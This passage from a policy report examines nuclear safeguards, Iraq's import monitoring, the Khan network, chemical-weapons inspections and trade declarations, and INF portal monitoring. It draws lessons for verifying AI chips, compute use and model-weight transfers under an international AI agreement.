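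Inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, so they combine quick, rough checks of many items with slow, precise measurements of a few. In a store of 100 cans, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, a thief could take 8 kilograms by emptying four cans. If inspectors weigh 44 cans at random, they have about a 91 percent chance of picking at least one empty can. A more careful thief could take 80 grams from every can instead. A rough check might miss that, but precisely measuring a few cans would reveal the loss. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent.

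Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating this work at every visit. If the seals are intact and the recordings show that nobody opened the store, the previous measurements still hold. Inspectors also compare the building with its declared floor plan, because an unreported room or exit could make diversion easy to hide. For some materials, operators must report each delivery and hold it for a set time so inspectors can arrive at short notice and check it.

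The IAEA also aims to detect a diversion before the state can finish a weapon, so it typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how much processing the material still needs before it can be used in a weapon. Critics say modern enrichment plants work too fast for these intervals. By the same reasoning, monthly visits could be enough to catch a 90-day training run, but no practical schedule of visits would catch a transfer of weights.

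Accounting is harder at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures the flow to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounts alone cannot show that nothing is missing, so inspectors depend more on seals, cameras and frequent visits. Compute accounting has the same weakness in a country with millions of chips.

### Iraq's undeclared plants

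Before 1991, the IAEA checked little beyond what states declared. Its standard agreement with NPT members, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, allowed special inspections at undeclared locations. But governments considered these appropriate only when the IAEA already had credible evidence of a violation, so it rarely carried them out.

Iraq had accepted such an agreement. Inspectors visited its declared facilities while a secret weapons program operated in adjacent buildings. Other governments did not learn how close Iraq had come to a weapon until after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

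Experts cited by Baker, who usually offer little evidence, suggest several reasons why negotiators left such a large gap. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought few states could build every stage of production on their own. They also considered far-reaching inspections politically unacceptable, and the IAEA had no good method of finding hidden plants. The Iraqi program showed that they could not rely on intelligence agencies alone.

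After 1991, the IAEA began to use powers it had always had. One was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory tests the cloth for traces of nuclear material. In 1997, governments also approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that adopt it must report on uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make nuclear equipment, even if these hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice. With some exceptions, they can also take samples anywhere in the country.

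The IAEA later began to plan inspections around each country as a whole. If a state has no plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, for example, inspectors can spend less time on its nuclear waste and more on its enrichment plants. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat this "State-level concept" as the latest of four main stages in the development of IAEA safeguards.

Even with these powers, the IAEA often cannot rule out hidden activity. For 2021, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 states, according to Hiroshima for Peace. It was still evaluating whether another 60 states that had adopted the protocol had undeclared material or activities. For those 60 states and 45 states without the protocol, it concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

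The safeguards system is weakest in the countries that matter most for an AI agreement. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA inspects only selected facilities, under voluntary offers, in the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes. Two of the five are the United States and China, and neither has ever accepted an international search for undeclared nuclear plants. An AI agreement might need a similar search for data centers.

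Intelligence agencies remain essential for finding hidden plants. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for three of the investigations, and the IAEA's own routine checks were not the main reason for any of the four.

### Lists, licenses and reports

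In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree to export certain items, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, only if the buyer accepts IAEA inspections. They call the list of these items the trigger list because exporting one triggers the inspection requirement. After the discoveries in Iraq, they added a second list for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

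The group has no inspectors. Each government decides which licenses to grant, investigates its own companies, and tells the other members when it has refused a sale. A buyer can therefore look for a country with weaker rules or less careful officials.

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA some information about this trade. A state must report its exports of listed equipment and materials within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so it may not report a January 1 shipment until May 30. The report includes the quantity, the date and the place of intended use, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm these details. The requirement does not cover items on the dual-use list or design information sent as a file.

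Trade records can still expose a false explanation years later. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy authority bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped deliveries after Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, which the IAEA later concluded was very likely a secret reactor. The barite records supported that conclusion, but they had not led anyone to the site while Syria was building it.

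*Iraq's Procurement Activities*, by UNMOVIC, describes in detail how a state can get around national licensing. UNMOVIC, a UN commission that inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003, studied the country's chemical, biological and missile programs. By 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers had contributed to those programs, and about 80 branches of foreign banks had handled the payments.

Export controls introduced in the 1980s caused shortages in Iraq, but it adapted by buying from countries without controls, using its oil and agriculture ministries as cover, and sending goods through several countries under false end-user certificates. It obtained over 1,000 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons through such channels. UNMOVIC concluded that licensing based only on a certificate, without a visit to the buyer, could not fully prevent this kind of diversion. Front companies and intermediaries have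 caused similar problems for American controls on AI chips.

### Monitoring Iraq's imports

After the Gulf War, the Security Council planned a much stricter system for Iraq. It would apply to dual-use trade once the Council relaxed its sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996) records the unanimous adoption of Resolution 1051, which put the system into effect. The details come from a report that Eitel (1995), in *Letter dated 7 December 1995*, had sent the Council as chairman of its sanctions committee:

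- Iraq and the supplier's government each had to announce a shipment in advance to a joint office of the IAEA and the UN inspectors. Each notice named the supplier, the goods, the recipient and the expected date.
- The office gave every transaction its own number, so that staff could match the two notices.
- Inspectors could tag equipment as it arrived and check later that it was still where Iraq had declared it.
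- Iraq had to keep contracts, shipping documents and letters of credit on file. Copies traveled with the goods to their final destination.
- Inspectors could visit any border crossing, or anywhere else in Iraq, without notice.

If inspectors found a listed item that Iraq had not reported, they would presume that it was for a banned weapon, so they did not have to prove the purpose of every dual-use machine. The UN Security Council required all states to send notices, including those outside the suppliers' groups. If goods passing through a country turned out to be going to Iraq, that country had to report them too.

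Requiring two notices works well against mistakes. If Iraq left out one shipment in ten and suppliers' governments independently overlooked one in ten, only one in a hundred would be missing from both sets of records. But a supplier and a buyer who agree to keep a shipment secret can make sure neither notice is sent. Inspectors then have to find the goods themselves, which is why the power to search was so important. According to Eitel's report, no other import or export control had comparable inspection rights.

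UNSCOM (1996), the commission that inspected Iraq until 1998, called the mechanism the final building block of its monitoring system. From 1996 to 1998, inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had used declared imports for banned weapons. They did find several cases of undeclared dual-use goods, which Iraq said it had bought from private traders on the "local market".

After the inspectors left in December 1998, suppliers' governments continued to send notices, but Iraq stopped sending its own. Over the next four years, Iraq imported at least 380 missile engines through a chain of trading companies and used some of its other missile imports in weapons that UNMOVIC later ruled illegal.

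UNMOVIC (2006) claimed "a high degree of confidence" that nobody had diverted the monitored dual-use goods to banned programs. It was partly judging its own work, and the claim is strongest for the years when inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* also acknowledges that inspections depended on military, political and economic pressure. The commission considers future inspectors unlikely to receive the same powers to go anywhere at any time.

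The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a narrower system of import monitoring, which required Iran to seek approval through the Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases abroad. Baker describes this procurement channel as the agreement's only new kind of monitoring, since the rest mostly extended existing methods. This system and the earlier one each covered a single country under heavy international pressure. An agreement between the United States and China would have to apply similar checks to two powerful states that could each refuse them.

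Much of the evidence in Iraq came from physical shipments. In one case, inspectors identified the foreign supplier of bacterial growth media from its packaging, and the supplier told them how much it had sold. They used those figures to press Iraq, which admitted parts of its biological weapons program in 1995. A transfer of model weights has no packaging to trace. If a foreign buyer pays for the model, investigators might still find a contract or a bank transfer, but an intruder who steals the weights leaves neither, and a government giving the model to an ally can avoid both.

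### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to a European uranium enrichment company. He took designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and later led Pakistan's enrichment program. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

They spread the work across several countries. For the Libyan order, a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and traders in Dubai forwarded them. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Malaysian police later accepted the factory's explanation that it had not known what the parts were for. A licensing official who saw only one step could easily have missed the order's purpose.

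American and British intelligence agencies uncovered the network, partly through informants. In October 2003, acting on their information, authorities diverted the ship BBC China to Italy and seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, and in December it announced it would give up its nuclear weapons program. The IAEA had inspected Libya under a comprehensive safeguards agreement for years without noticing the program. Baker lists human sources and intercepted shipments among the methods intelligence agencies use to monitor nuclear trade.

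Once Libya cooperated, investigators could examine the machines, compare them with the suppliers' records and testimony, and remove the equipment from the country.

Khan's network had also stored designs, including some for nuclear weapons, as electronic files. Swiss investigators found such files on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked with Khan. In 2008 Switzerland's president confirmed that the government had destroyed the files to keep them from spreading. The following year, Swiss authorities announced that copies of some of them were in the prosecutors' archive.

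Nobody could establish who else held copies. The network's customers and suppliers lived in many countries, and any of them could have copied a file without anything going missing. Many also had good reason to lie. Pakistan pardoned Khan in 2004 and did not let the IAEA question him directly. Even if everyone involved had cooperated fully, they could have revealed only the copies they knew about.

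In April 2004, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of materials and technology for weapons of mass destruction. The resolution addressed some of the legal gaps that Khan's suppliers had used, but it did not create an inspectorate to search for illicit transfers.

### How far the record can be trusted

Baker compares three kinds of nuclear agreement: those against the spread of weapons, American-Russian limits on weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, but weaker predecessors failed repeatedly. For example, verification under comprehensive safeguards agreements without the Additional Protocol did not detect secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, Yugoslav weapons research, or South Korean purchases abroad.

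The record for declared plants is better. In about fifty years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. The first inspections in North Korea showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had admitted. Inspections probably deterred some diversions. But states may have avoided diverting material from declared plants because secret ones seemed safer, so the record cannot show how often inspectors would have caught a serious attempt.

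There is much less evidence about the Additional Protocol. Baker finds only one country, Iran, that appears to have pursued a weapon while the protocol was being applied there, although Iran denies it. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three suspected sites, and other governments had told them about at least some of those sites. It was still unclear exactly what Iran had done or how long the activity had gone unnoticed.

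A perfect record over a few attempts is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that catches only half of all attempts would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The record also omits any violation that remains secret. Baker thinks there are probably few of these, because states usually want others to know that they have nuclear weapons, and new leaders sometimes reveal old programs.

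His favorable finding also provides little evidence about export verification. The strongest systems in his review mainly check nuclear sites, deployed weapons or explosions rather than exports, so their success is better evidence for monitoring production than for monitoring transfers.

### Chips as material and weights as designs

Baker argues that the main problems of verifying large-scale AI training could become no worse than those governments have already managed in nuclear arms control. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they can expand later. By his rough estimate, the direct cost of inspections might be about the same as that of nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA's safeguards budget was about $150 million in 2022. His estimate covers only training that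 needs large numbers of specialized chips.

Within those limits, accounting for chips resembles accounting for uranium and plutonium, because advanced chips are also scarce and countable. Their production is even more concentrated than the supply of uranium. Baker suggests that inspectors could adapt nuclear accounting methods to check where chips are and whether anyone has tampered with them.

Chip-hours are less like plutonium because inspectors can't measure them after the fact. If inspectors doubt last year's plutonium accounts, they can measure the remaining stock again. To find out how an operator used past chip-hours, they need logs, saved weights or repeated calculations. Training also releases nothing like the particles that can reveal enrichment. An inspector who enters a hall after the operator has removed the chips may be able to tell that it was a data center, but not what anyone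 trained there.

Finding an undeclared data center proves less than finding an undeclared enrichment plant. A state has hardly any peaceful reason to hide an enrichment plant from the IAEA, so discovering one is strong evidence of a weapons program. An undeclared data center might be doing ordinary work, so inspectors would need further evidence before accusing its owner of training a forbidden model.

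Model weights, like Khan's electronic designs, are easy to copy and hide. But someone who receives a weapon design has more left to do than someone who receives weights. They must obtain nuclear material, which requires a large plant or a supplier, and then build the weapon, which gives inspectors a second chance to detect the project. The nuclear regime can therefore survive the loss of some designs as long as it keeps control of the material.

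Someone who steals a model's weights already has the product of the training run, and can run the model on too few chips for most compute monitoring to detect. They may be able to use it at once for some purposes, such as hacking. Other uses leave more time to respond. A person who wants the model's help to make a biological weapon, for example, still needs a laboratory and materials.

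## Chemical weapons inspections and trade declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons and applies international checks to both factories and trade. Nuclear exporters, by contrast, mostly police their own sales. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects plants and compares members' import and export declarations. Many of the chemicals it monitors are ordinary industrial goods, so inspectors have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, as inspectors of AI chips and models would.

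### Schedules and thresholds

Negotiators sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because a state could convert some of these plants to make weapons. The site counts come from the OPCW's 2024 annual report (OPCW 2025).

| Category | Typical chemicals | Yearly output that a plant must declare | Sites open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
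|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons such as sarin, with almost no peaceful use | Over 100 grams; any amount for research on protection | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Weapon ingredients with limited industrial use | Over 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Over 30 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Unlisted products | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some riskier types | 4,441 | 137 |

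The output threshold for routine inspections is higher than the threshold for declarations. For Schedule 2 chemicals it is ten times as high, so only half of the 457 declared Schedule 2 plants are open to inspection.

### What inspectors find at plants

Inspectors compare a plant with its declaration and check that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, according to India's national authority for the convention, NACWC (2024). The 200 inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance, but they found issues needing further attention on 11 visits and recommended adding information to the declaration after 108. Three plants did not qualify for inspection because of errors in their declarations.

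This record is better evidence about careless paperwork than about secret weapons programs, since a state would probably make weapons at a site it had not declared. Inspectors also visit only about 3 percent of plants in the largest category each year. If the OPCW chose among them purely at random, a given plant would have a 27 percent chance of at least one visit in ten years.

Inspectors visiting data centers at that rate would have less than a 1 percent chance of arriving during a particular 90-day training run. Infrequent visits work better for detecting chemicals because residues can last for years. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research center in Barzah, and six years later Syria had still not given them enough information to resolve the issue.

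### Managed access

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their production methods. The convention therefore allows managed access, a set of rules that lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to compliance. That state may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not serve a banned purpose.

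The host can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products. Inspectors compare samples with a reference database, which held mass spectra, a kind of chemical fingerprint, for 4,711 substances at the end of 2024. If the instrument shows only matches with listed chemicals, inspectors can learn that a plant's equipment contains no sarin without learning the recipe for its pesticide. This is a working example of what Daley calls filterability. Inspectors seldom use sampling and analysis at industrial plants, though. They did so in only six of the 200 plant inspections in 2024, and in none in 2021 or 2022.

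Inspectors could apply the physical rules of chemical inspections to a data center with few changes. The operator could cover its screens while inspectors chose racks at random and checked serial numbers. The chemical test is much harder to copy, because a forbidden training run has no fixed signature. It may use the same code as a permitted run and differ only in how long it lasts.

### Why nobody requests challenge inspections

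Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop such a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. Under MIRI's draft AI agreement, by contrast, an inspection can go ahead only if that agreement's council approves it by consensus.

The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. In the meantime, inspectors may watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. Five days is plenty of time to erase logs or walk out with a drive full of model weights, though too little to remove 32,000 chips from a building unnoticed.

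No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the OPCW again recorded none in 2024. Governments have not requested one even when they suspected non-compliance. For example, the U.S. government's *Condition 10(C) Report* covering 2021 describes American efforts to address non-compliance by Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria, but the United States did not request a challenge inspection of any of them.

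States probably avoid requesting challenge inspections for political reasons. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state may retaliate by requesting an inspection of its own. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site. Governments have milder options, such as asking for clarification or inviting inspectors to their own territory. Ukraine invited inspectors in 2024, and laboratories found the riot control agent CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench. American law also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, which makes it awkward for the United States to demand access elsewhere.

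An inspection that finds nothing can also leave the accuser worse off. Suppose a government is 70 percent sure that a site holds banned weapons, and inspectors would find them half the time if they were there. The inspection has a 65 percent chance of finding nothing. If that happened, the government would still think it slightly more likely than not that the weapons were there, but the suspect could claim that international inspectors had cleared it.

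Challenge inspections may still deter some violations, because a state planning one cannot be sure that its rivals will never request an inspection. But states would be just as reluctant to request them under an AI agreement that relied on them to find hidden data centers. One remedy is to give each side a yearly quota of visits that it is expected to use, so that a request no longer amounts to an accusation.

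### Comparing exports with imports

The sending and receiving governments must both notify the OPCW before each transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical and then declare it in their annual reports. For 2023, members declared just 29 of these transfers. Both governments had notified and declared 28 of them, and only the recipient had reported the other.

For Schedules 2 and 3, governments report only yearly totals. Companies tell their national authority how much of each chemical they sent to or received from each country. The authority adds these figures and sends the totals to the OPCW, whose secretariat compares the exporter's total with the importer's. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (Stimson Center, 2022) describes two kinds of mismatch. In the first, one state declares exports above the threshold but the receiving state declares no imports. In the second, both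 states declare the trade but their totals differ by more than the threshold.

Members declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023. Of the 807 that exceeded the declaration threshold, 567 (70 percent) had declarations that did not match. These mismatches involved 89 countries. The rate was similar for 2019, for which the Stimson Center reports 581 mismatches among 817 transfers, or 71 percent.

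### Innocent causes of mismatches

Most of these mismatches probably have nothing to do with weapons. The Stimson Center (2023) simulated cases involving customs unions, free trade zones, wrong chemical names and different national rules on which mixtures count. A shipment that enters a free trade zone may not appear in the host country's import figures.

OPCW guidance (2022) describes another common mistake, in which a government counts the weight of a whole mixture instead of only the listed chemical in it. If 100 tonnes of a solution contain 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, the exporter may declare 100 tonnes and the importer 40. The 60-tonne difference is twice the 30-tonne threshold.

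Import and export declarations can also disagree because countries use different thresholds or count a shipment in different years. Britain applies no minimum when it compiles national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), while other countries may leave out small amounts. If 50 tonnes leave a port in December and arrive in January, the exporter counts them in one year and the importer in the next, which can produce a mismatch in both years even when both countries report honestly.

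Some declarations also arrive late. The OPCW (2026) found that 21 states with activities to declare had missed the March 2025 deadline for their 2024 declarations. The secretariat cannot complete a comparison until it has both totals.

Declaring only combined figures protects companies' business secrets but makes mismatches between countries' declarations hard to explain. The US government, for example, adds up all companies' trade in a Schedule 3 chemical for each destination and sends the OPCW only the totals. If one country declares 240 tonnes and its partner 200, the OPCW's secretariat cannot tell which shipment caused the difference. It has to ask both governments, which may then have to question every company that traded the chemical.

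### How much a mismatch reveals

If two of the 807 transfers concealed a diversion to a weapons program, and both produced a mismatch, an analyst picking a transfer at random would have about a 1 in 404 chance of finding one of them. Comparing totals first and picking from the 567 mismatches would hardly narrow the search, since the chance would rise only to about 1 in 284.

If better reporting cut the rate of innocent mismatches from 70 to 5 percent, about 42 mismatches would remain, including the two diversions. An analyst who picked one at random would then have a 1 in 21 chance of finding a diversion, which is high enough to justify investigating all of them. The value of comparing declarations therefore depends mostly on how accurately honest traders report.

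Declarations can also match when there has been a violation. The importer can declare a shipment correctly and later use the chemical in a weapon, or the buyer and seller can agree to report the same false figure. Differences below the threshold do not count, so 29 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical could go missing without creating an official discrepancy.

The Stimson Center is testing a shared electronic ledger to reduce the errors. Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues' *MATCH 2.0 Enters Demonstration and Live Testing Phase* describes a prototype that keeps an unchangeable record of each transaction and aligns the records of companies and national authorities while keeping business data confidential. The ledger could remove many innocent mismatches, but it would not reveal a shipment that neither side entered.

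### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid air strikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus. It declared 26 locations connected with its weapons program. Other countries destroyed the declared chemicals after their removal from Syria in 2014.

OPCW specialists soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. Syria amended it 20 times under their questioning, adding a production plant, four research facilities, a substantial amount of munitions, and work on six more chemical agents. By the end of 2024 the specialists had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. They knew the declaration was incomplete but could not establish where any remaining weapons were.

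That changed after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The new government gave inspectors documents and access to sites, and let them interview people who had worked on the program. Samples from buried, decaying barrels contained chemical warfare agents. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that a team found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets in May 2026. The OPCW has information on more than 100 further locations that may have been involved in the program.

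UN News' *Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack, and that the UN's disarmament chief said the new government's help had made the breakthrough possible. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* reports that she later confirmed inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August.

Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo after the OPCW learned of them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

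The bombs could still be found more than twelve years after Syria's first declaration. If a government had secretly given a model's weights to an ally, the next government would have no way to know how many copies existed. The Khan network's electronic designs posed the same problem.

### Which half works better

Plant inspections have produced better evidence than trade declarations. Inspectors can compare a declaration with the plant itself, question the staff and take samples. Even visits that find no violation often lead to corrections in the declaration. When the import and export totals that countries declare don't match, the difference can rarely be traced to a particular shipment, and no well-known case exists in which it exposed a weapons program. In Syria, the crucial evidence came from searching sites, reading documents and talking to people, most of it under powers far broader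 than those of a routine inspection.

Inspections cost the OPCW more per site than declarations, which cover far more activity for less money, although companies and national authorities do much of the work on them. At the 2024 average number of inspector-days per inspection in each category, visiting every eligible plant once a year would take about 45,000 inspector-days, some twenty times the current effort. That would require about 227 inspectors instead of 11, if each could spend 200 days a year in the field. Declarations also have a drawback, since sorting out 567 mismatches takes a great deal of correspondence and yields little information about weapons.

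Inspections are possible because states declare where their plants are. The Schedule 1 figures also suggest that paired reporting can be accurate when there are few transfers and both sides report each one individually.

### Paired reports for models and chips

Comparing two declarations works best when a fixed quantity moves from one place to another, because someone then has to explain any shortfall. Copying weights creates no shortfall, and if the recipient of a secret transfer does not declare it, there is nothing to compare.

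Paired reporting could still help with licensed transfers of weights to named data centers. The exporter would report the file's hash, the destination and the date, and the recipient's government would report the hash of the file that arrived. Each transfer would have its own number, as imports did under the UN system for Iraq. No such system exists for weights, and the registry that China introduced in 2026 collects reports only from exporters.

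Hashes would avoid much of the confusion in chemical declarations, because two files either match or don't, and nobody has to agree on concentrations or yearly totals. If an exporter reported twelve deliveries and the recipients' governments confirmed eleven, officials would know which delivery to ask about. They would also have a list of data centers to inspect. A recipient that fine-tuned or compressed the model would have to register the new version.

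Such a system would catch lost or misdirected deliveries and intermediaries who sent a file somewhere the license did not allow. It would also make later lies riskier, because a company that had confirmed receiving a model could not plausibly deny having it. It would do nothing about theft or unregistered copies made by the recipient.

Chips are much better suited to paired reporting. Shipping a chip removes it from the warehouse's stock, and its serial number lets officials match individual items instead of totals. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs figures for servers shows that even crude comparisons can point to smuggling when one country records the goods and the other does not.

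Declarations can work in a similar way for rented computing power, because a customer cannot use the same chip-hour twice. A cloud company and its customer could each declare how many chip-hours the customer rented. If a developer declared 20 million chip-hours and its suppliers together declared 69 million, the difference would be enough for most of a training run of 10^26 FLOP at the rate assumed earlier. These declarations would not cover developers that own their chips.

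A system of paired declarations also needs both the exporting and the importing country to take part. Seven members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three states outside it, which have no duty to file a matching declaration. A registry shared only by the United States and China would have the same gap whenever either country licensed a model to a company in a third country, unless the license required that company's government to report the delivery.

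## Inspecting what leaves a missile factory

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors watched crews burn, cut up, crush or launch the 2,692 missiles the two countries declared. The ban on making new ones needed another kind of check, because a Soviet factory was still assembling a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one. So the two governments agreed to station inspectors permanently at the factory gate, a method called portal monitoring.

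### A difference of twenty centimeters

The factory was at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Ural region. Workers there had assembled the banned SS-20 and continued to assemble the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to the American inspection agency's official history, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar-looking first stages, came in canisters of similar size and weight, and left the plant in similar railcars. But the SS-25's second stage was longer, at 3.07 meters compared with 2.87 meters for the SS-20's.

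Satellites could not see that difference through a canister. An inspector inside the assembly hall could have seen it, but would also have seen much else about the newest Soviet missile. The treaty therefore kept American inspectors out of the plant and let them check what came out of it. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years.

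The United States assembled no missile that posed the same problem. For reciprocity, it let the Soviet Union monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. If, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went a year without assembling the similar missile, both countries would lose the right to monitor.

### The procedure at the gate

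The treaty allowed each plant one main gate, the portal, and at most two other exits. The two governments settled the detailed rules in December 1989 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. Votkinsk had one rail line and one road through its portal, and no other exit. The Americans patrolled the 4.7-kilometer perimeter, and aircraft could not land inside it except in an emergency.

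Under the 1989 rules, a shipment left Votkinsk in these steps:

1. The plant gave the inspectors at least 30 minutes' notice of any large vehicle and declared whether it held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20.
2. Infrared sensors measured every departing vehicle. If a railcar, or the cargo section of a truck, was shorter than 14 meters, it left without further checks.
3. If a longer vehicle carried no declared missile, the plant opened it. The Soviet side then had to show that any container large enough for an SS-20 did not hold one.
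4. If the vehicle carried a declared missile, inspectors measured its canister and took an X-ray image of the second stage inside.
5. Eight times a year, inspectors could also have a canister opened and measure the missile directly.

The size limit at Magna was lower, at 3.25 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter, because the banned object was one stage of a missile. Soviet inspectors opened and measured cargo this large and had no X-ray machine. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, but few were large enough to need close inspection. Inspectors did not measure passenger cars at the side exits.

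Opening eight canisters a year would have been a weak check by itself. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and one was an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. Opening eight canisters at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If eight of the 80 were SS-20s, the inspectors would miss all of them about 40 percent of the time. The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, was meant to check every declared missile.

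The rules also limited what Americans could learn from CargoScan. They could image only the second stage and a small margin at each end, a total of 3.39 meters. Soviet staff placed radiation detectors on the railcar to confirm where the beam had gone. If an image showed more than the rules allowed, the inspectors had to erase it and start again. Like the OPCW's chemical tests, CargoScan could check compliance while revealing little else, because one length measurement was enough to distinguish the permitted object from the banned one. The lengths differed by about 7 percent, more than the measuring errors of up to 3 percent that the two sides tolerated for missiles covered by the treaty.

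### The dispute of March 1990

American inspectors arrived in July 1988, but the X-ray equipment was not installed until January 1990. The next month, Soviet officials raised objections about radiation safety, operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The American commander thought the treaty and the new rules already resolved them.

On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Americans asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused because it had not yet accepted the scanner as ready. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building beside the gate, under constant American watch, while their governments discussed the problem. On March 9 Soviet officials announced that they were taking the railcar away. They agreed to open the missile's canister for a visual check, but two more missiles left that day after only manual measurements, according to the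 same Federation of American Scientists history.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do within the rules. The machine was in regular use by the end of March. Lifflander (2015), writing in The Moscow Times, calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's implementation.

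The inspectors had worked for almost 21 months without the instrument that Washington considered critical. They could still patrol the fence, measure vehicles and open a few canisters, so cheating would have carried some risk throughout. The two governments also had a permanent commission for technical disputes. According to the U.S. Department of State, the commission had met 26 times by 2001, and the parties had amended the 1989 rules 16 times.

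### People and costs

The first American team at Votkinsk had 24 members. By September 1988 a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, had 23 people there, including engineers, linguists, medical staff and cooks. Later inspectors worked 12-hour shifts and lived in a compound of about 2.5 acres beside the plant. They had to ask permission a day in advance to leave the compound, and always went out with an escort.

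The inspecting country paid for its team's stay. Housing for the Soviet team in Utah cost $1.6 million, or about $53,000 for each of 30 inspectors, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In January 1989 the US Air Force needed ten cargo flights to bring furnishings and equipment for the American team's buildings. These figures leave out salaries, rotation flights and the X-ray system, so the whole program must have cost far more.

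By May 2001 the United States had carried out 540 INF inspections and the other parties 311, according to the U.S. Department of State. Interfax's *RF, US MILITARY OBSERVERS HOLD LAST ROTATION UNDER INF TREATY* gives 770 and 440, all at the missile plants. The official American count is probably more reliable. Neither count measures the work of the inspectors who were continuously on duty at the plant gates.

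### The end of monitoring

INF inspections ended at midnight on May 31, 2001, as the treaty provided. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. Russia had the option to do similar monitoring in the United States but had not used it.

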